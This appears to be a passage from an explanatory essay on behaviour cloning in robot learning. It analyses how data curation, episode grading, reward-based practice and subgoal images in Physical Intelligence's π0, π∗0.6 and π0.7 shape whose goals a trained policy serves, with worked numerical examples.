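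The second stage, post-training, trained the policy further on a smaller dataset for one task. The simplest tasks needed 5 hours of recordings and the most complex needed 100 or more. These recordings were meant to show "a consistent and fluent strategy".

Black and colleagues explain why they wanted both kinds of recording. People rarely make mistakes in the high-quality recordings, so a policy trained only on those doesn't learn to recover from mistakes. A policy trained only on the broader, lower-quality recordings doesn't learn to work efficiently. A policy trained on both should imitate the good recordings as far as it can, and use recoveries from the others when something goes wrong.

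Suppose operators fold 1,000 shirts, and in 200 of the folds they drop a sleeve and pick it up again. If a curator keeps only the 800 clean folds, the policy gets no examples of how to recover from a dropped sleeve, and the robot will sometimes drop one anyway. Plain cloning on all 1,000 folds includes those examples, but the policy also learns to copy the drops. Training on all the folds first and then on the 800 clean ones makes drops rarer. The policy may still be able to recover from a drop, because the clean folds contain no dropped sleeves that would teach it a different response.

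Black and colleagues compared the full recipe with pretraining alone and with training only on the post-training data. They ran ten trials on each of seven long tasks, including folding laundry from a bin, assembling a cardboard box and packing eggs. The full recipe generally did best and earned more than half of the possible points on every task. Pretraining helped most on the hardest tasks.

These results support training in two stages, but they don't show how much selecting the demonstrations contributed. None of the three versions was post-trained on an equal amount of unselected data, so the gain over pretraining alone could come from extra training on the task.

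The company could not have built the post-training dataset just by selecting the best pretraining data, because four of the seven tasks did not occur in pretraining and needed other recordings. Some of the consistency in those recordings may come from instructions that operators received beforehand, and whoever gave such instructions was acting as a task-setter rather than a curator.

### How much each task counts

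A curator also decides how heavily to weight the recordings that stay in. Difficult tasks such as folding laundry were overrepresented in Physical Intelligence's data, so Black and colleagues weighted each combination of task and robot by $n^{0.43}$, where $n$ is its number of samples. A combination with ten times as many samples as another therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight ($10^{0.43}$).

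If one task has ten times as many samples as another on the same robot, plain cloning gives it 91% of the total weight, in effect using an exponent of 1. An exponent of 0 would give each task 50%. An exponent of 0.43 gives the larger task 73%, and each of its samples counts about a quarter as much as a sample from the smaller task.

An ideal clone would behave the same way under all three weightings if the instruction always identified the task. The weights change how often "fold the shirt" appears in training, but not how likely each movement is given that instruction. The weights matter in practice because a real network can't fit everything equally well, and because different tasks can share an instruction or lead to similar situations.

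Parekh and colleagues tested how well a policy performs on a part of its task that has a small share of the demonstrations. In a simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table, and an already trained policy supplied the demonstrations. They started with 21 demonstrations per region, then reduced one region to 9 and raised the other two to 27, which kept the total at 63. Over ten training runs per dataset, success in the reduced region fell significantly, whichever region it was. The demonstrations in that region were also less varied, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their smaller share. But they also report that giving each region equal weight improved success without any new demonstrations.

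Weighting behaviours equally can favour the easier ones. Parekh and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to throw a ball at a moving target and to drop a ball into a large bin. Throwing is harder and needs more precision, so with equal weights the robot may drop the ball almost perfectly and still throw badly. Another method raises the weight of whichever behaviour is furthest from a target accuracy, but somebody has to choose the targets. The people who demonstrated the throws and drops may have had no view on how much each should count. Black and colleagues call the weighting of pretraining data an open problem.

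### Why selection acts as a reward

Discarding episodes can change what the ideal clone does, even within a single task. Let $\mu(\tau)$ be the frequency of episode $\tau$ among everything the operators recorded, and let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if the episode passes the curator's check and 0 if it fails. Cloning only the episodes that pass means maximising

$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[R(\tau)\,\log \pi(\tau)\big]$$

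where $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy produces the episode. Its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the individual actions, plus terms for how the cloth and the arm respond, which training can't change. The formula is therefore the ordinary cloning objective with every failed episode multiplied by zero.

Let $Z$ be the fraction of episodes that pass. Among those, episode $\tau$ has frequency $\mu(\tau\mid\text{pass})=\mu(\tau)R(\tau)/Z$, so we can rewrite the objective as

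$$Z\sum_\tau \mu(\tau\mid\text{pass})\,\log\pi(\tau) \;=\; -Z\,\Big[H\big(\mu(\cdot\mid\text{pass})\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid\text{pass})\,\|\,\pi\big)\Big]$$

As in the derivation for several demonstrators, this is highest when the two distributions agree. The ideal clone therefore reproduces the operators' behaviour conditional on passing the check. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that training a language model only on rewarded examples pulls it towards a version of the data weighted by reward.

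Reinforcement learning would instead maximise $J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]$, the rate at which the policy's own episodes pass. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two objectives through the inequality $x\ge 1+\log x$:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\tau \mu(\tau)\,\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\;\ge\;\sum_\tau\mu(\tau)R(\tau)\Big[1+\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\Big]=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[R(\tau)\log\pi(\tau)\big]+\text{constant}$$

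Cloning the selected episodes therefore raises a lower bound on the policy's pass rate. Engineers who run only a cloning algorithm are still pursuing a reward defined by the curator's check. Qin and Springenberg say this connection was already known in reinforcement learning but underexplored for large models.

The result holds only if the reward is the check itself, so a curator who cares about creases but only checks that the shirt ends up rectangular is rewarding the shape, whether or not the shirt is creased. The policy must also do only things that the operators sometimes did. Qin and Springenberg start training from a copy of the operators' full behaviour, obtained if necessary by cloning all the data first. π0's two stages resemble this procedure only loosely, since some of its post-training tasks were new. The guaranteed minimum becomes less informative as the policy moves away from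 what the operators did.

### A thousand folds

Suppose operators record 1,000 folds, 600 by method A and 400 by method B. Half of the A folds and 90% of the B folds pass a check for neatness. The curator keeps the folds that pass, 300 by A and 360 by B, so A's share falls from 60% to about 45%. No operator changed method, and the curator may never have looked at which methods they used. If the clone sticks to whichever method it starts with, it will use A in about 45% of its folds.

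How neat those folds are depends on why the operators' folds failed. If careless movements caused the failures, the check removes those movements from the data, and an ideal clone could pass every time. If method A instead fails half the time even with careful folding, the clone passes 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, compared with 66% for the operators. In that case, a policy trained by reinforcement learning would always use method B, which passes 90% of the time.

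We can calculate the guaranteed minimum for this second case. If $a$ is the clone's share of method A, the right-hand side of the inequality is

$$0.3\Big(1+\log\frac{a}{0.6}\Big)+0.36\Big(1+\log\frac{1-a}{0.4}\Big)$$

| Share of method A | Guaranteed minimum pass rate | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, from cloning all folds | 66% | 66% |
| 45%, from cloning folds that pass | 69% | 72% |
| 10% | 41% | 86% |
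| 0% | None | 90% |

The guaranteed minimum is highest at 45%, so cloning converges there even though using A less often would produce more neat folds. Qin and Springenberg describe a similar problem with two levers, one that always gives a reward and one that gives a reward half the time. If demonstrators pull both equally often, a policy cloned from the rewarded pulls will choose the better lever only two-thirds of the time.

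Engineers can get closer to the best policy by running the clone, filtering its folds with the same check, and retraining it on those that pass. Each round multiplies the odds of A against B by 5/9, so A's share falls to 32% after the second round and 20% after the third. Le Roux and colleagues explain that training without failed examples keeps the model close to its data, so it can make only limited progress before somebody has to collect more.

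Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested on language models whether a tighter bound improves results. They trained a model on 10,000 medical questions with correct answers. Plain cloning averaged 33.4% on three medical tests. A method that tightens the bound and also penalises drift from the original model reached 42.0%. Tightening the bound without the penalty gave 29.2%, below the 31.4% the model scored before this training. Cloning good examples can therefore earn much less reward than is available, at least in language models, but a tighter bound doesn't help on its own.

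A rule that keeps only one method changes A's share more than the neatness check does, because it takes that share to 0% or 100%. Physical Intelligence's demand for a consistent strategy is closer to such a rule. A curator can judge the neatness of a single fold but has to compare folds to judge consistency. In the example, the 600 folds by method A are as consistent with each other as the 400 by method B, so the curator still has to choose a method. A curator who follows the majority of the operators will keep A, and one who cares most about neatness will keep B.

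### Letting a program choose

Several recent methods automate the selection. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each demonstration helps the trained policy succeed. The robot completes the task in all the starting demonstrations, so a check for success would keep every one.

1. They train a policy on all the demonstrations by plain cloning.
2. They run the policy a number of times and score each run +1 for success or −1 for failure.
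3. For every action in these runs, they estimate how its log-probability would change if a given demonstration counted slightly more in training. They use an influence function, which calculates this from the trained network without training it again.
4. They add up the changes within each run, multiply the sum by the run's score and average over all runs. They then remove the demonstrations with the lowest results. The same ranking can help them choose which new demonstrations to add.

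Suppose that giving one demonstration more weight would raise the total for each of six successful runs by 0.02, and the total for each of four failed runs by 0.05. Leaving out a constant factor, the demonstration's score is (6 × 0.02 − 4 × 0.05)/10 = −0.008. The operator completed the task, but the program would rank the demonstration low because it raises the likelihood of the policy's failures more than that of its successes.

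Agia and colleagues report that diffusion policies trained on less than 33% of the robomimic data, chosen this way, can match the state of the art. They report similar gains on real robots.

CUPID ranks demonstrations by the standard of whoever scores the test runs. If that person counts a fold as a success only when the collar faces up, demonstrations that lead to other folds rank lower, whatever instructions the operators had. The ranking also depends on the test conditions, because some demonstrations may help in bright light and others in dim light.

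Demo-SCORE, another method from 2025, also depends on somebody's judgement of success. According to Agia and colleagues, it trains classifiers to tell a policy's successful runs from its failed ones and uses them to filter the demonstrations. They object that such methods can pick out features that merely coincide with success. If a robot succeeds more often with red shirts because they happen to be made of stiffer cloth, a classifier could favour demonstrations with red shirts even though the colour didn't affect the result. CUPID is meant to avoid this by estimating each demonstration's effect on the policy's actions.

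Other researchers score demonstrations by mutual information, which measures how much one quantity, such as the situation, reveals about another, such as the action. This needs no test runs, so nobody has to judge the robot's success. The method's designers set the standard, based on their view of what makes a recording useful. A measure of predictability alone could rate an operator who reliably folds shirts badly as highly as one who reliably folds them well.

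Agia and colleagues found that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes led to worse policies than choosing them at random. Even a sensible-looking filter, such as keeping only the best operators, can fail. In Robomimic, which grades its operators, the policy with memory did worse when it learned from the two best operators alone than when it also learned from the two worst.

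### Does the policy carry the curator's goal?

One argument that selecting the demonstrations adds a goal is that the curator's choice explains behaviour that the operators' habits don't. In the example of the 1,000 folds, those habits alone would lead us to expect method A in 60% of the robot's folds. The robot uses it in only 45%, and we have to mention the neatness check to explain the difference. The policy's history also supports the argument, since the robot folds as it does partly because somebody kept the neat folds. If selection for an outcome is enough to ascribe a goal, then the robot's behaviour serves the goal of neatness, and the curator set that goal.

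Can-Paired strengthens the argument because its operator intended both endings, putting the can in the bin and tossing it. If a curator discards the tosses, the operator's intentions can't explain why a robot trained on the remaining demonstrations only tries to put the can in the bin.

A curator who only selects demonstrations still has a great deal of control over what a policy learns, as an editor who only cuts scenes does over what a film is about. A defender of the view that policies carry only their operators' intentions can reply that selection merely reweights what operators did. If nobody folded a shirt around a board, no filter will put that method in the data, and a curator who asked for new recordings to get it would be acting as a task-setter. Every fold that survives the check also came from someone who was trying to fold a shirt. This limits what a curator can achieve, but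 the curator, rather than the operators, still decides which folds the policy is trained on.

The defender's better objection is that the policy need not represent the filter's purpose. One curator might check for neatness because customers complained about creases, and another because neat folds score well in a benchmark. If both keep the same 660 folds, they get the same policy. The policy may not represent neatness either, since it learns the movements in neat folds and not the check for neatness. Suppose the robot is given a linen shirt, which method B creases and method A doesn't, and nobody recorded any folds with linen. A curator who saw the results would prefer A, but the clone may well keep using B in about 55% of its folds.

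The objection is correct, but it applies equally to the operators, whose recordings don't show their motives either. If a policy has to represent a purpose to carry it, neither the movements nor the filter shows that it carries anybody's. If someone's choices only need to have directed the behaviour towards an outcome, the curator qualifies as well as the operators. The defender can't hold curators to the strict standard and operators to the lenient one. So a policy trained on filtered data doesn't carry only its operators' intentions, unless the filter happens to leave the mixture of those intentions unchanged.

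The curator's choice is also permanent for a policy trained this way, because a user can't ask for behaviour that the filter has removed. For π0.7, Physical Intelligence instead kept poor episodes and labelled them, which leaves part of the choice to whoever writes the prompt.

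## π0.7: graded episodes and machine demonstrators

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. Its training data includes labelled recordings of slow, clumsy and failed attempts, as well as episodes in which an earlier policy controlled the robot instead of a person. The policy-controlled episodes often had no operator, which counts against the view that a cloned policy carries only its operators' intentions.

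### What the labels say about an episode

Ai and colleagues call the labels episode metadata.

| Label | In training | When the robot runs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 timesteps | The 15th percentile of episode lengths for the task |
| Quality | A person's grade from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot made a mistake in this stretch of the episode, as judged by a person | Always "false" |

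Most of the company's robots run at 50 timesteps a second, so 500 timesteps last ten seconds. The 15th percentile is a fast time because only 15% of the task's recorded episodes were shorter.

The labels go into the prompt as text, after the instruction. In one example, the task is to peel vegetables, the current step is to pick up the peeler, the speed is 8,000 timesteps (2 minutes 40 seconds), the quality is 5 and the mistake label is "false". Training still uses the cloning objective, so the network learns to predict the recorded movements whatever the grade. From a grade-2 episode, it learns what people do in grade-2 episodes. Ai and colleagues also leave out all three labels in 15% of the training examples, and in the rest they drop each label with a probability of 5%. All three labels therefore appear about 73% of the time (0.85 × 0.95³), and the network also learns to act without them.

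In training, a label describes something that has already happened, but when the robot runs, the same words serve as a request for a fold it hasn't made yet. Lynch and Sermanet did something similar with play data, using the last image of a recorded window as its goal.

Someone who wants a shirt folded gives the instruction, but in these experiments the engineers set the speed, grade and mistake labels. A user with access to those labels could ask for a slow or sloppy fold, and the policy was trained on examples of both.

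### How a grade chooses between operators

Suppose operators X and Y recorded 200 folds of equal length. X recorded 50, of which 40 got the top grade. Y recorded 150, of which only 10 did. Without labels, Y's share of the mixture is 75%. If the prompt asks for quality 5, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(Y\mid 5)=\frac{p(5\mid Y)\,p(Y)}{p(5\mid X)\,p(X)+p(5\mid Y)\,p(Y)}=\frac{\frac{10}{150}\times 0.75}{\frac{40}{50}\times 0.25+\frac{10}{150}\times 0.75}=0.2$$

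Y's share falls from 75% to 20%. A curator who discarded every fold below the top grade would get the same mixture but lose the other 150 folds. Those folds stay in π0.7's training data, so it can still learn from them how cloth behaves, and a different prompt can bring back the behaviour they show.

The labels can also favour different demonstrators. Suppose 4 of X's 40 top-graded folds and 6 of Y's 10 were as fast as the prompt requires. When the prompt specifies both speed and quality, Y's share of the matching folds is 60%. An engineer who adds the speed label therefore makes the robot fold more like Y, perhaps without knowing that Y exists.

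Asking for a speed doesn't guarantee it, either. Suppose a careful fold always takes 60 seconds, while flicking the shirt open takes 30 seconds if it works and 120 if it doesn't, with equal odds. Every 30-second episode in the data is a successful flick, so a policy prompted for 30 seconds will always flick. It will average 75 seconds, longer than the careful fold. The network in Douglas and colleagues' padlock game made a related error, because it also learned from successes that depended on something outside its control. Asking for the 15th percentile instead of the fastest time on record probably reduces this risk, since fewer episodes at that speed should depend on luck.

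The mistake label adds information that the movements lack. An annotator who marks a dropped sleeve as a mistake is assuming something about what the operator wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't supply this kind of assumption. The assumption can also be wrong, as it would be for the deliberate tosses in Can-Paired.

### Eight laundry policies

Ai and colleagues tested the labels on a task in which the robot takes a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, folds it and stacks it. They graded the operators' recorded episodes for speed and fold quality, then made four datasets from the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the episodes and from all of them. On each dataset they trained one policy with labels and one without.

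The best 30% of the episodes make up all of the smallest dataset, 60% of the next, 37.5% of the third and 30% of the largest. A policy cloned without labels imitates the whole mixture, so the average quality of what it imitates falls as the dataset grows. Ai and colleagues state that such policies can get worse with more data, while policies trained with labels keep improving. The scores appear only in a chart, so we can't tell from the text how much the labels help.

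We would expect the decline without labels from the mixture formula. Choosing better demonstrators can't explain the improvement with labels, because every episode added to the best 30% ranked below the ones already there. Probably the poorer episodes show the robot more situations and more ways to recover, and the labels keep it from copying their clumsiness. Mandlekar and colleagues had a similar result without labels, when recordings from the two worst operators improved a policy with memory.

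The experiment favoured the labels in one respect, because Ai and colleagues sorted the episodes by speed and quality, which the labels also describe. It doesn't show that the labels would settle differences nobody graded, such as which sleeve to fold first. But the finding extends beyond this laundry task. Ai and colleagues also trained a version of π0.7 without metadata and compared the two on making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. The version without metadata did worse on every task, most noticeably in throughput, the number of successes per hour.

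For each of the four datasets, the policies with and without labels learned from the same recordings by the same operators. The annotators' grades and the engineers' prompt can therefore explain why one policy folds better than the other, but the operators' intentions can't.

If the operators were all trying to fold laundry neatly and quickly, the grades plausibly only help the policy do what they wanted. But when annotators and operators disagree about what a good fold is, a prompt for quality 5 favours the annotators' taste. For example, an annotator might mark down every fold with visible sleeves, even though some operators left the sleeves visible on purpose.

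### Guidance: more than the best episodes show

A prompt for quality 5 makes the policy imitate the top-graded episodes. Ai and colleagues could push it further with classifier-free guidance. At each step in which flow matching refines a movement, the policy makes one prediction with the labels and one without, and the difference between them gets extra weight. In terms of probabilities, their formula amounts to

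$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid\text{labels})\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid\text{labels})}{\pi(a\mid\text{no labels})}\right)^{\beta}$$

With a weight $\beta$ of 0, this is ordinary prompting. Ai and colleagues used weights of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2.

Suppose an operator can grip a shirt by the hem or by the collar. A quarter of all folds have the top grade, and operators grip the hem in half of those. In folds with any lower grade, they grip it one time in six. All operators follow this pattern. Over all folds, the probability of the hem is then 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1/6 = 0.25. At a weight of 1.3, the two grips get these scores:

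$$\text{hem: } 0.5\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.25}\right)^{1.3}\approx 1.231\qquad\text{collar: } 0.5\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.75}\right)^{1.3}\approx 0.295$$

The guided policy grips the hem with probability 1.231/(1.231 + 0.295), or about 0.81. At a weight of 2.2, the probability is 0.92. No individual operator gripped the hem that often, nor did the operators as a group at any grade. A mixture of the grades could only produce rates from 17% to 50%.

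Each grip is still one that people used, and a curator could reach 81% by picking individual folds. But here the figure comes from applying a weight that an engineer chose to a contrast that the annotators created. Guidance can also amplify a preference for the hem even if gripping it doesn't cause good folds. This would happen if annotators gave high grades to folds on tidy tables and operators at those tables preferred the hem.

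When movements are continuous, guidance can change the movements themselves as well as how often each option occurs. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used guidance on an earlier policy from the company and found that high weights can push movements to the edge of what the policy has learned, which can make the robot overly aggressive. They preferred moderate weights, such as 1.5 to 2.5. On their scale, 1 is ordinary prompting, so this range corresponds to 0.5 to 1.5 in the formula above. If the formulas printed in both papers are the ones actually used, two of π0.7's three weights are above this range.

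### How π∗0.6 learned from a reward

π∗0.6 matters here for another reason, because π0.7 learned from recordings of it at work. The company announced it in November 2025 as a policy that improves through practice. Amin and colleagues trained it as follows.

1. The policy attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over to correct a mistake.
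2. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images and the instruction how many timesteps remain until success.
3. The value function is used to estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much better things went after the action than expected. An action whose advantage exceeds a threshold gets the label "positive", and the rest get "negative".
4. The policy learns to predict the actions in all the data collected so far, with the advantage label in its prompt.
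5. The robot runs with the label "positive", and the team can repeat the process with the new attempts.

The value function rests on this reward:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last timestep of a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last timestep of a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other timestep}\end{cases}$$

Each timestep subtracts one point, so faster successes score higher. A failure subtracts another $C_{\text{fail}}$ points. Suppose one way of folding takes 400 timesteps and never fails, while a quicker way takes 300 and fails 2% of the time. The safe way loses about 400 points and the quick way loses about $300+0.02\,C_{\text{fail}}$ on average, so the quick way scores better only if $C_{\text{fail}}$ is below 5,000. Amin and colleagues say only that they chose a large constant so that failed attempts would score low.

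To estimate the advantage when specialising the policy for a task, they look 50 timesteps, or one second, ahead:

$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+49} r_i+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

Here $V(o_t)$ is the value function's prediction from observation $o_t$. Suppose it predicts 1,000 remaining timesteps now and 900 a second later. Leaving out a rescaling step, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot progressed 50 timesteps further than predicted. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250.

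Amin and colleagues also had to choose the threshold, which they usually set so that about 40% of the new data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts they allowed only about 10%, because the policy already succeeded at that task but was slow. They counted every operator correction as positive, whatever the value function predicted, so the operator's judgement overrode the reward there. They call this reasonable if experts always correct well.

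The advantage label works like π0.7's grades. If a firm tug and a gentle pull are equally common in the data, and the tug is labelled positive 60% of the time but the pull only 20%, a policy prompted with "positive" will tug 75% of the time. *ExToken* (2026), which summarises the method, describes the result as an approximately improved policy that favours actions with positive advantage. π∗0.6's network only learned to predict recorded actions, but many of those recordings were of its own earlier attempts and a reward determined which of them to favour, so π∗0.6 counts as a product of reinforcement learning.

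Practice more than doubled throughput on espresso and a varied set of laundry, compared with the version that had learned the task only from demonstrations, and cut failures by about half. On T-shirts and shorts, the team ran two rounds of 300 attempts without operator corrections, and throughput rose by 50%.

In another experiment, a fold counted as a success only if the collar was centred and facing upwards. The team laid the shirt out in a position from which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The method can only favour what the policy already does occasionally, so the movement itself was not new. The rule about the collar came from the people who defined success, not from the operators, who had changed nothing between the two versions.

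### Imitating an earlier policy

π0.7's training data includes attempts that earlier models made while the company was testing them, as well as those that π∗0.6 made during its training. Ai and colleagues compare this to distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce what others do. They left out machine attempts from the tests meant to measure how π0.7 generalises. Some of the remaining episodes contain two demonstrators, because an operator took over partway through.

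Physical Intelligence says its single π0.7 model matches the separate π∗0.6 specialists on laundry, espresso and boxes, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 has higher throughput than the specialists on varied laundry and boxes. A copy can therefore outperform the policy it learned from, as the chess networks of Zhang and colleagues outperformed weak players, although π0.7 also learned from many other demonstrators.

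To see how much the machine attempts contributed, Ai and colleagues trained a version of π0.7 without them. It did significantly worse on all the tasks from the π∗0.6 work, and the gap was again clearest in throughput. The comparison shows that recordings of policies at work are useful, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of π∗0.6's attempts, because the team removed those of all earlier policies together. It also doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of more data.

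The labels probably increase the machines' influence. Suppose people recorded 1,000 folds, 200 of them both fast and top-graded, and π∗0.6 recorded 500, 400 of them both fast and top-graded. π∗0.6 would then have supplied a third of all the folds, but two thirds (400 of 600) of those that match a prompt for a fast, top-graded fold. Its share would be higher among the matching folds because π∗0.6 was already trained with a reward for quick successes, which π0.7's prompt also specifies.

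### Whose goal an optimised demonstrator passes on

When people demonstrate a fold, we can ask them what they were trying to do. When π∗0.6 folded a shirt on its own, there was no human operator to ask. The engineers wanted the attempt in order to test or improve that policy, and they also used it as a demonstration for π0.7. If π0.7 learns from such attempts to keep the collar facing up, there are several candidates for whose goal that could be.

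The operators have some claim to the policy's goals, because π∗0.6 started from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. They supplied the movements that practice later refined, including the occasional fold with the collar up. But if they were indifferent to the collar, their intentions don't explain why the robot now gets it right nearly every time. Their intentions also don't explain why it folds T-shirts and shorts faster, because that improvement came from practice without corrections.

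The people who defined success and wrote the reward have a better claim. If they had asked for the collar to face down, the same procedure would have favoured the opposite attempts, and π0.7 would have had different folds to copy. Their aim can influence π0.7 even though its own training includes no reward, and even if the engineers who trained it never thought about collars. Judged by its history, then, a cloned policy can serve a goal set by a reward that somebody else used to train a different network.

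π∗0.6 may also have had a goal of its own and passed it on. The ground of prediction supports this, since "a quick fold with the collar up" describes π∗0.6's behaviour well after training, and π0.7 can inherit that description along with the behaviour. The causal ground gives less support. The closest thing to a representation of the goal is the value function, which estimates how far the robot is from success, but it is a separate network used only to label the training data. When π∗0.6 runs, the advantage label is set to "positive". π0.7 learns from the resulting movements and never receives the value function.

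π∗0.6 may still have formed some internal representation of a finished fold, and π0.7 may have formed one too. Copying the movements neither guarantees this nor rules it out. We do know where the search for faster folds took place, which was in the cycle of attempts, labels and retraining that the engineers ran. As described, neither policy continues that search while folding a shirt.

The claim that a cloned policy carries a mixture of its operators' intentions fails more clearly for π0.7 than for π0, where a curator could only choose among things that operators had done. A defender of the claim can still reasonably say that the policy has no goals of its own, since people wrote the reward and judged the attempts, but this traces the goal to people who never operated the robot.

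### The October 2026 release

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets customers train its latest models on their own demonstrations. Its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), says the newest model is more capable and needs less data to adapt. The announcement is about access and doesn't set out a new way to grade episodes or reward policies. In late October, π0.7 was still the most recent policy on the company's list of releases.

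The service does change who makes the decisions. According to Physical Intelligence, its partners improved their robots by collecting demonstrations, training a model, testing it and using the failures to decide what to record next. One partner, Almond, spent four days on this cycle teaching the two-armed robot it builds to smooth the edges of spacers used in the robot's own assembly. Almond's staff acted as task-setters and curators, since they decided what the robot should do and could judge whether it had done it well. But the model they started from already reflected Physical Intelligence's choices about training data, so some of a customer's robot's habits may come from people who had never heard of the job.

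## π0.7 under reversed instructions and on a new robot

In most tests of a cloned policy, the user asks for what the operators usually did in the same scene. If the robot succeeds, we can't tell whether it followed the command or the operators' habit. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on tasks where the two conflict, and on a robot that the operators' usual movements don't suit.

### Dishes in the trash

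Physical Intelligence's operators cleared tables by putting rubbish in a trash bin and dishes in a tub. In the test, the team told the robot to do the opposite with seven dishes and utensils and five pieces of rubbish. The robot earned a point for each object it put in the container the instructions called for. A robot that followed its operators' habit would score 0, and one that chose a container at random for each object would average 6 out of 12.

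For another task, the company had collected recordings of operators moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but not the reverse. The team asked the robot to take a plate of frozen food out of the microwave and put it in the fridge. Four of the six points were for opening and closing the two doors, so a robot could score well without moving the plate.

π0.5 and π0.6 struggled with both reversed tasks, and π0.7 did significantly better. When π0.7 puts a plate in the trash on request, the operators have supplied the movements for picking it up and letting it go, but none of them was trying to throw dishes away. The goal came from the person who gave the command.

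The microwave task was harder, and Ai and colleagues describe generated subgoal images as critical for success. A person could also talk the robot through the task one step at a time. The team then trained another network on such spoken steps to give the commands in place of the coach, and the robot did roughly as well as with a live coach. The robot had learned its movements from operators, but it learned the order of the steps from the coach's words, without anyone steering the arms again.

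### What a subgoal image is

π0.7 uses subgoal images. Each one shows what one of the robot's cameras should see once the robot has completed its current step. An image can show how to grip a handle, which an instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify.

1. A person or a separate network names the next step.
2. An image generator, which the team calls a world model, receives the step, the current camera images and the episode metadata. It draws the desired result as seen by the front camera and the two wrist cameras.
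3. π0.7 receives the drawings as part of its prompt and predicts movements that lead from the current view to the drawn one.
4. The world model draws new images when the step changes, or after four seconds.

The world model learned from recordings that annotators had cut into steps. The last frame of each step was the image it learned to draw, much as the last frame of a window served as its goal in play data. Ai and colleagues built the world model from BAGEL, which generates and edits images, and also trained it on videos of people and on open image collections. It could therefore draw a plate going into a fridge even though the robot data contained no reversed version of the task.

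The user decides to have the plate put in the fridge, but the world model may determine which shelf it goes on. Neither the user nor an operator has then chosen the shelf, just as nobody chose the can of 7UP for RT-2.

Subgoal images also bear on the causal ground for ascribing a goal, which requires that a representation of the outcome cause the movements. A subgoal image meets this requirement for the current step. But a different network produces the image, so it is evidence that the combined system represents a goal, not that π0.7 does so on its own.

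### Why a clone can ignore its instruction

Cloning trains a policy to use the instruction only if this helps it predict the operator's movements. Suppose 100 episodes begin with a cup on a table. In 98 of them, the instruction is to clear the table and the operator puts the cup in the tub. In the other two, the instruction is to throw the cup away, and the operator does so. A policy that ignores the instruction does best by giving the tub a probability of 0.98. Its average log-probability for the choice of container is then 0.98 × log 0.98 + 0.02 × log 0.02, or about −0.10. A policy that uses the instruction can reach 0, an improvement of 0.10. The improvement would be 0.69 if the two instructions were equally common, and zero if all 100 episodes were about clearing the table.

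Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this limit as an inequality:

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The left side measures how much knowing the instruction $\ell$ reduces uncertainty about the action $a$, and vice versa, when the scene $v$ is already known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains when the scene is known. It is zero if each scene comes with only one instruction.

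Lian and colleagues tested this by training a policy on LIBERO without any instructions and comparing it with the usual version.

| LIBERO test suite | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three suites, each scene is used for only one task, so the policy can identify the task from the scene. In the Goal suite, different tasks share the same objects in the same places, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. Without instructions, the policy did about as well there as if it had picked one of the suite's ten tasks at random. With instructions, it succeeded nearly every time, so cloning can produce a policy that uses its instructions when the recorded scenes don't reveal the task. Whoever decides which tasks operators perform in which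 scenes therefore affects how far the policy follows its user's instructions.

Real recordings seem to fall in between. On BridgeData V2 and the RT-1 recordings, the prediction error was 0.13 for the policy without instructions and 0.08 for the policy with them. The first error is about 60% higher, so the instructions were helping, although Lian and colleagues call the two errors comparable. Their method adds a training term that favours actions that make the instruction easier to infer than it is from the scene alone. It raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in a simulated test with unfamiliar-looking scenes.

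### The brake light

Ignoring the instruction is an example of a wider problem that *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls causal misidentification. A clone learns what accompanies an expert's actions and may rely on something that did not cause them. In the paper's main example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It drives badly on the road because the light only comes on once the car is already braking.

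De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving-simulator experiment in which a policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one without them, but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). Predicting operators' actions well is therefore weak evidence that a clone responds to the same things the operators did.

Operators clearing a table put a cup in the tub because they saw it was a dish and had been told to clear the table. A cloned policy that relies only on the sight of the cup has learned only one of these two reasons, and nobody will notice the omission until someone changes the instruction.

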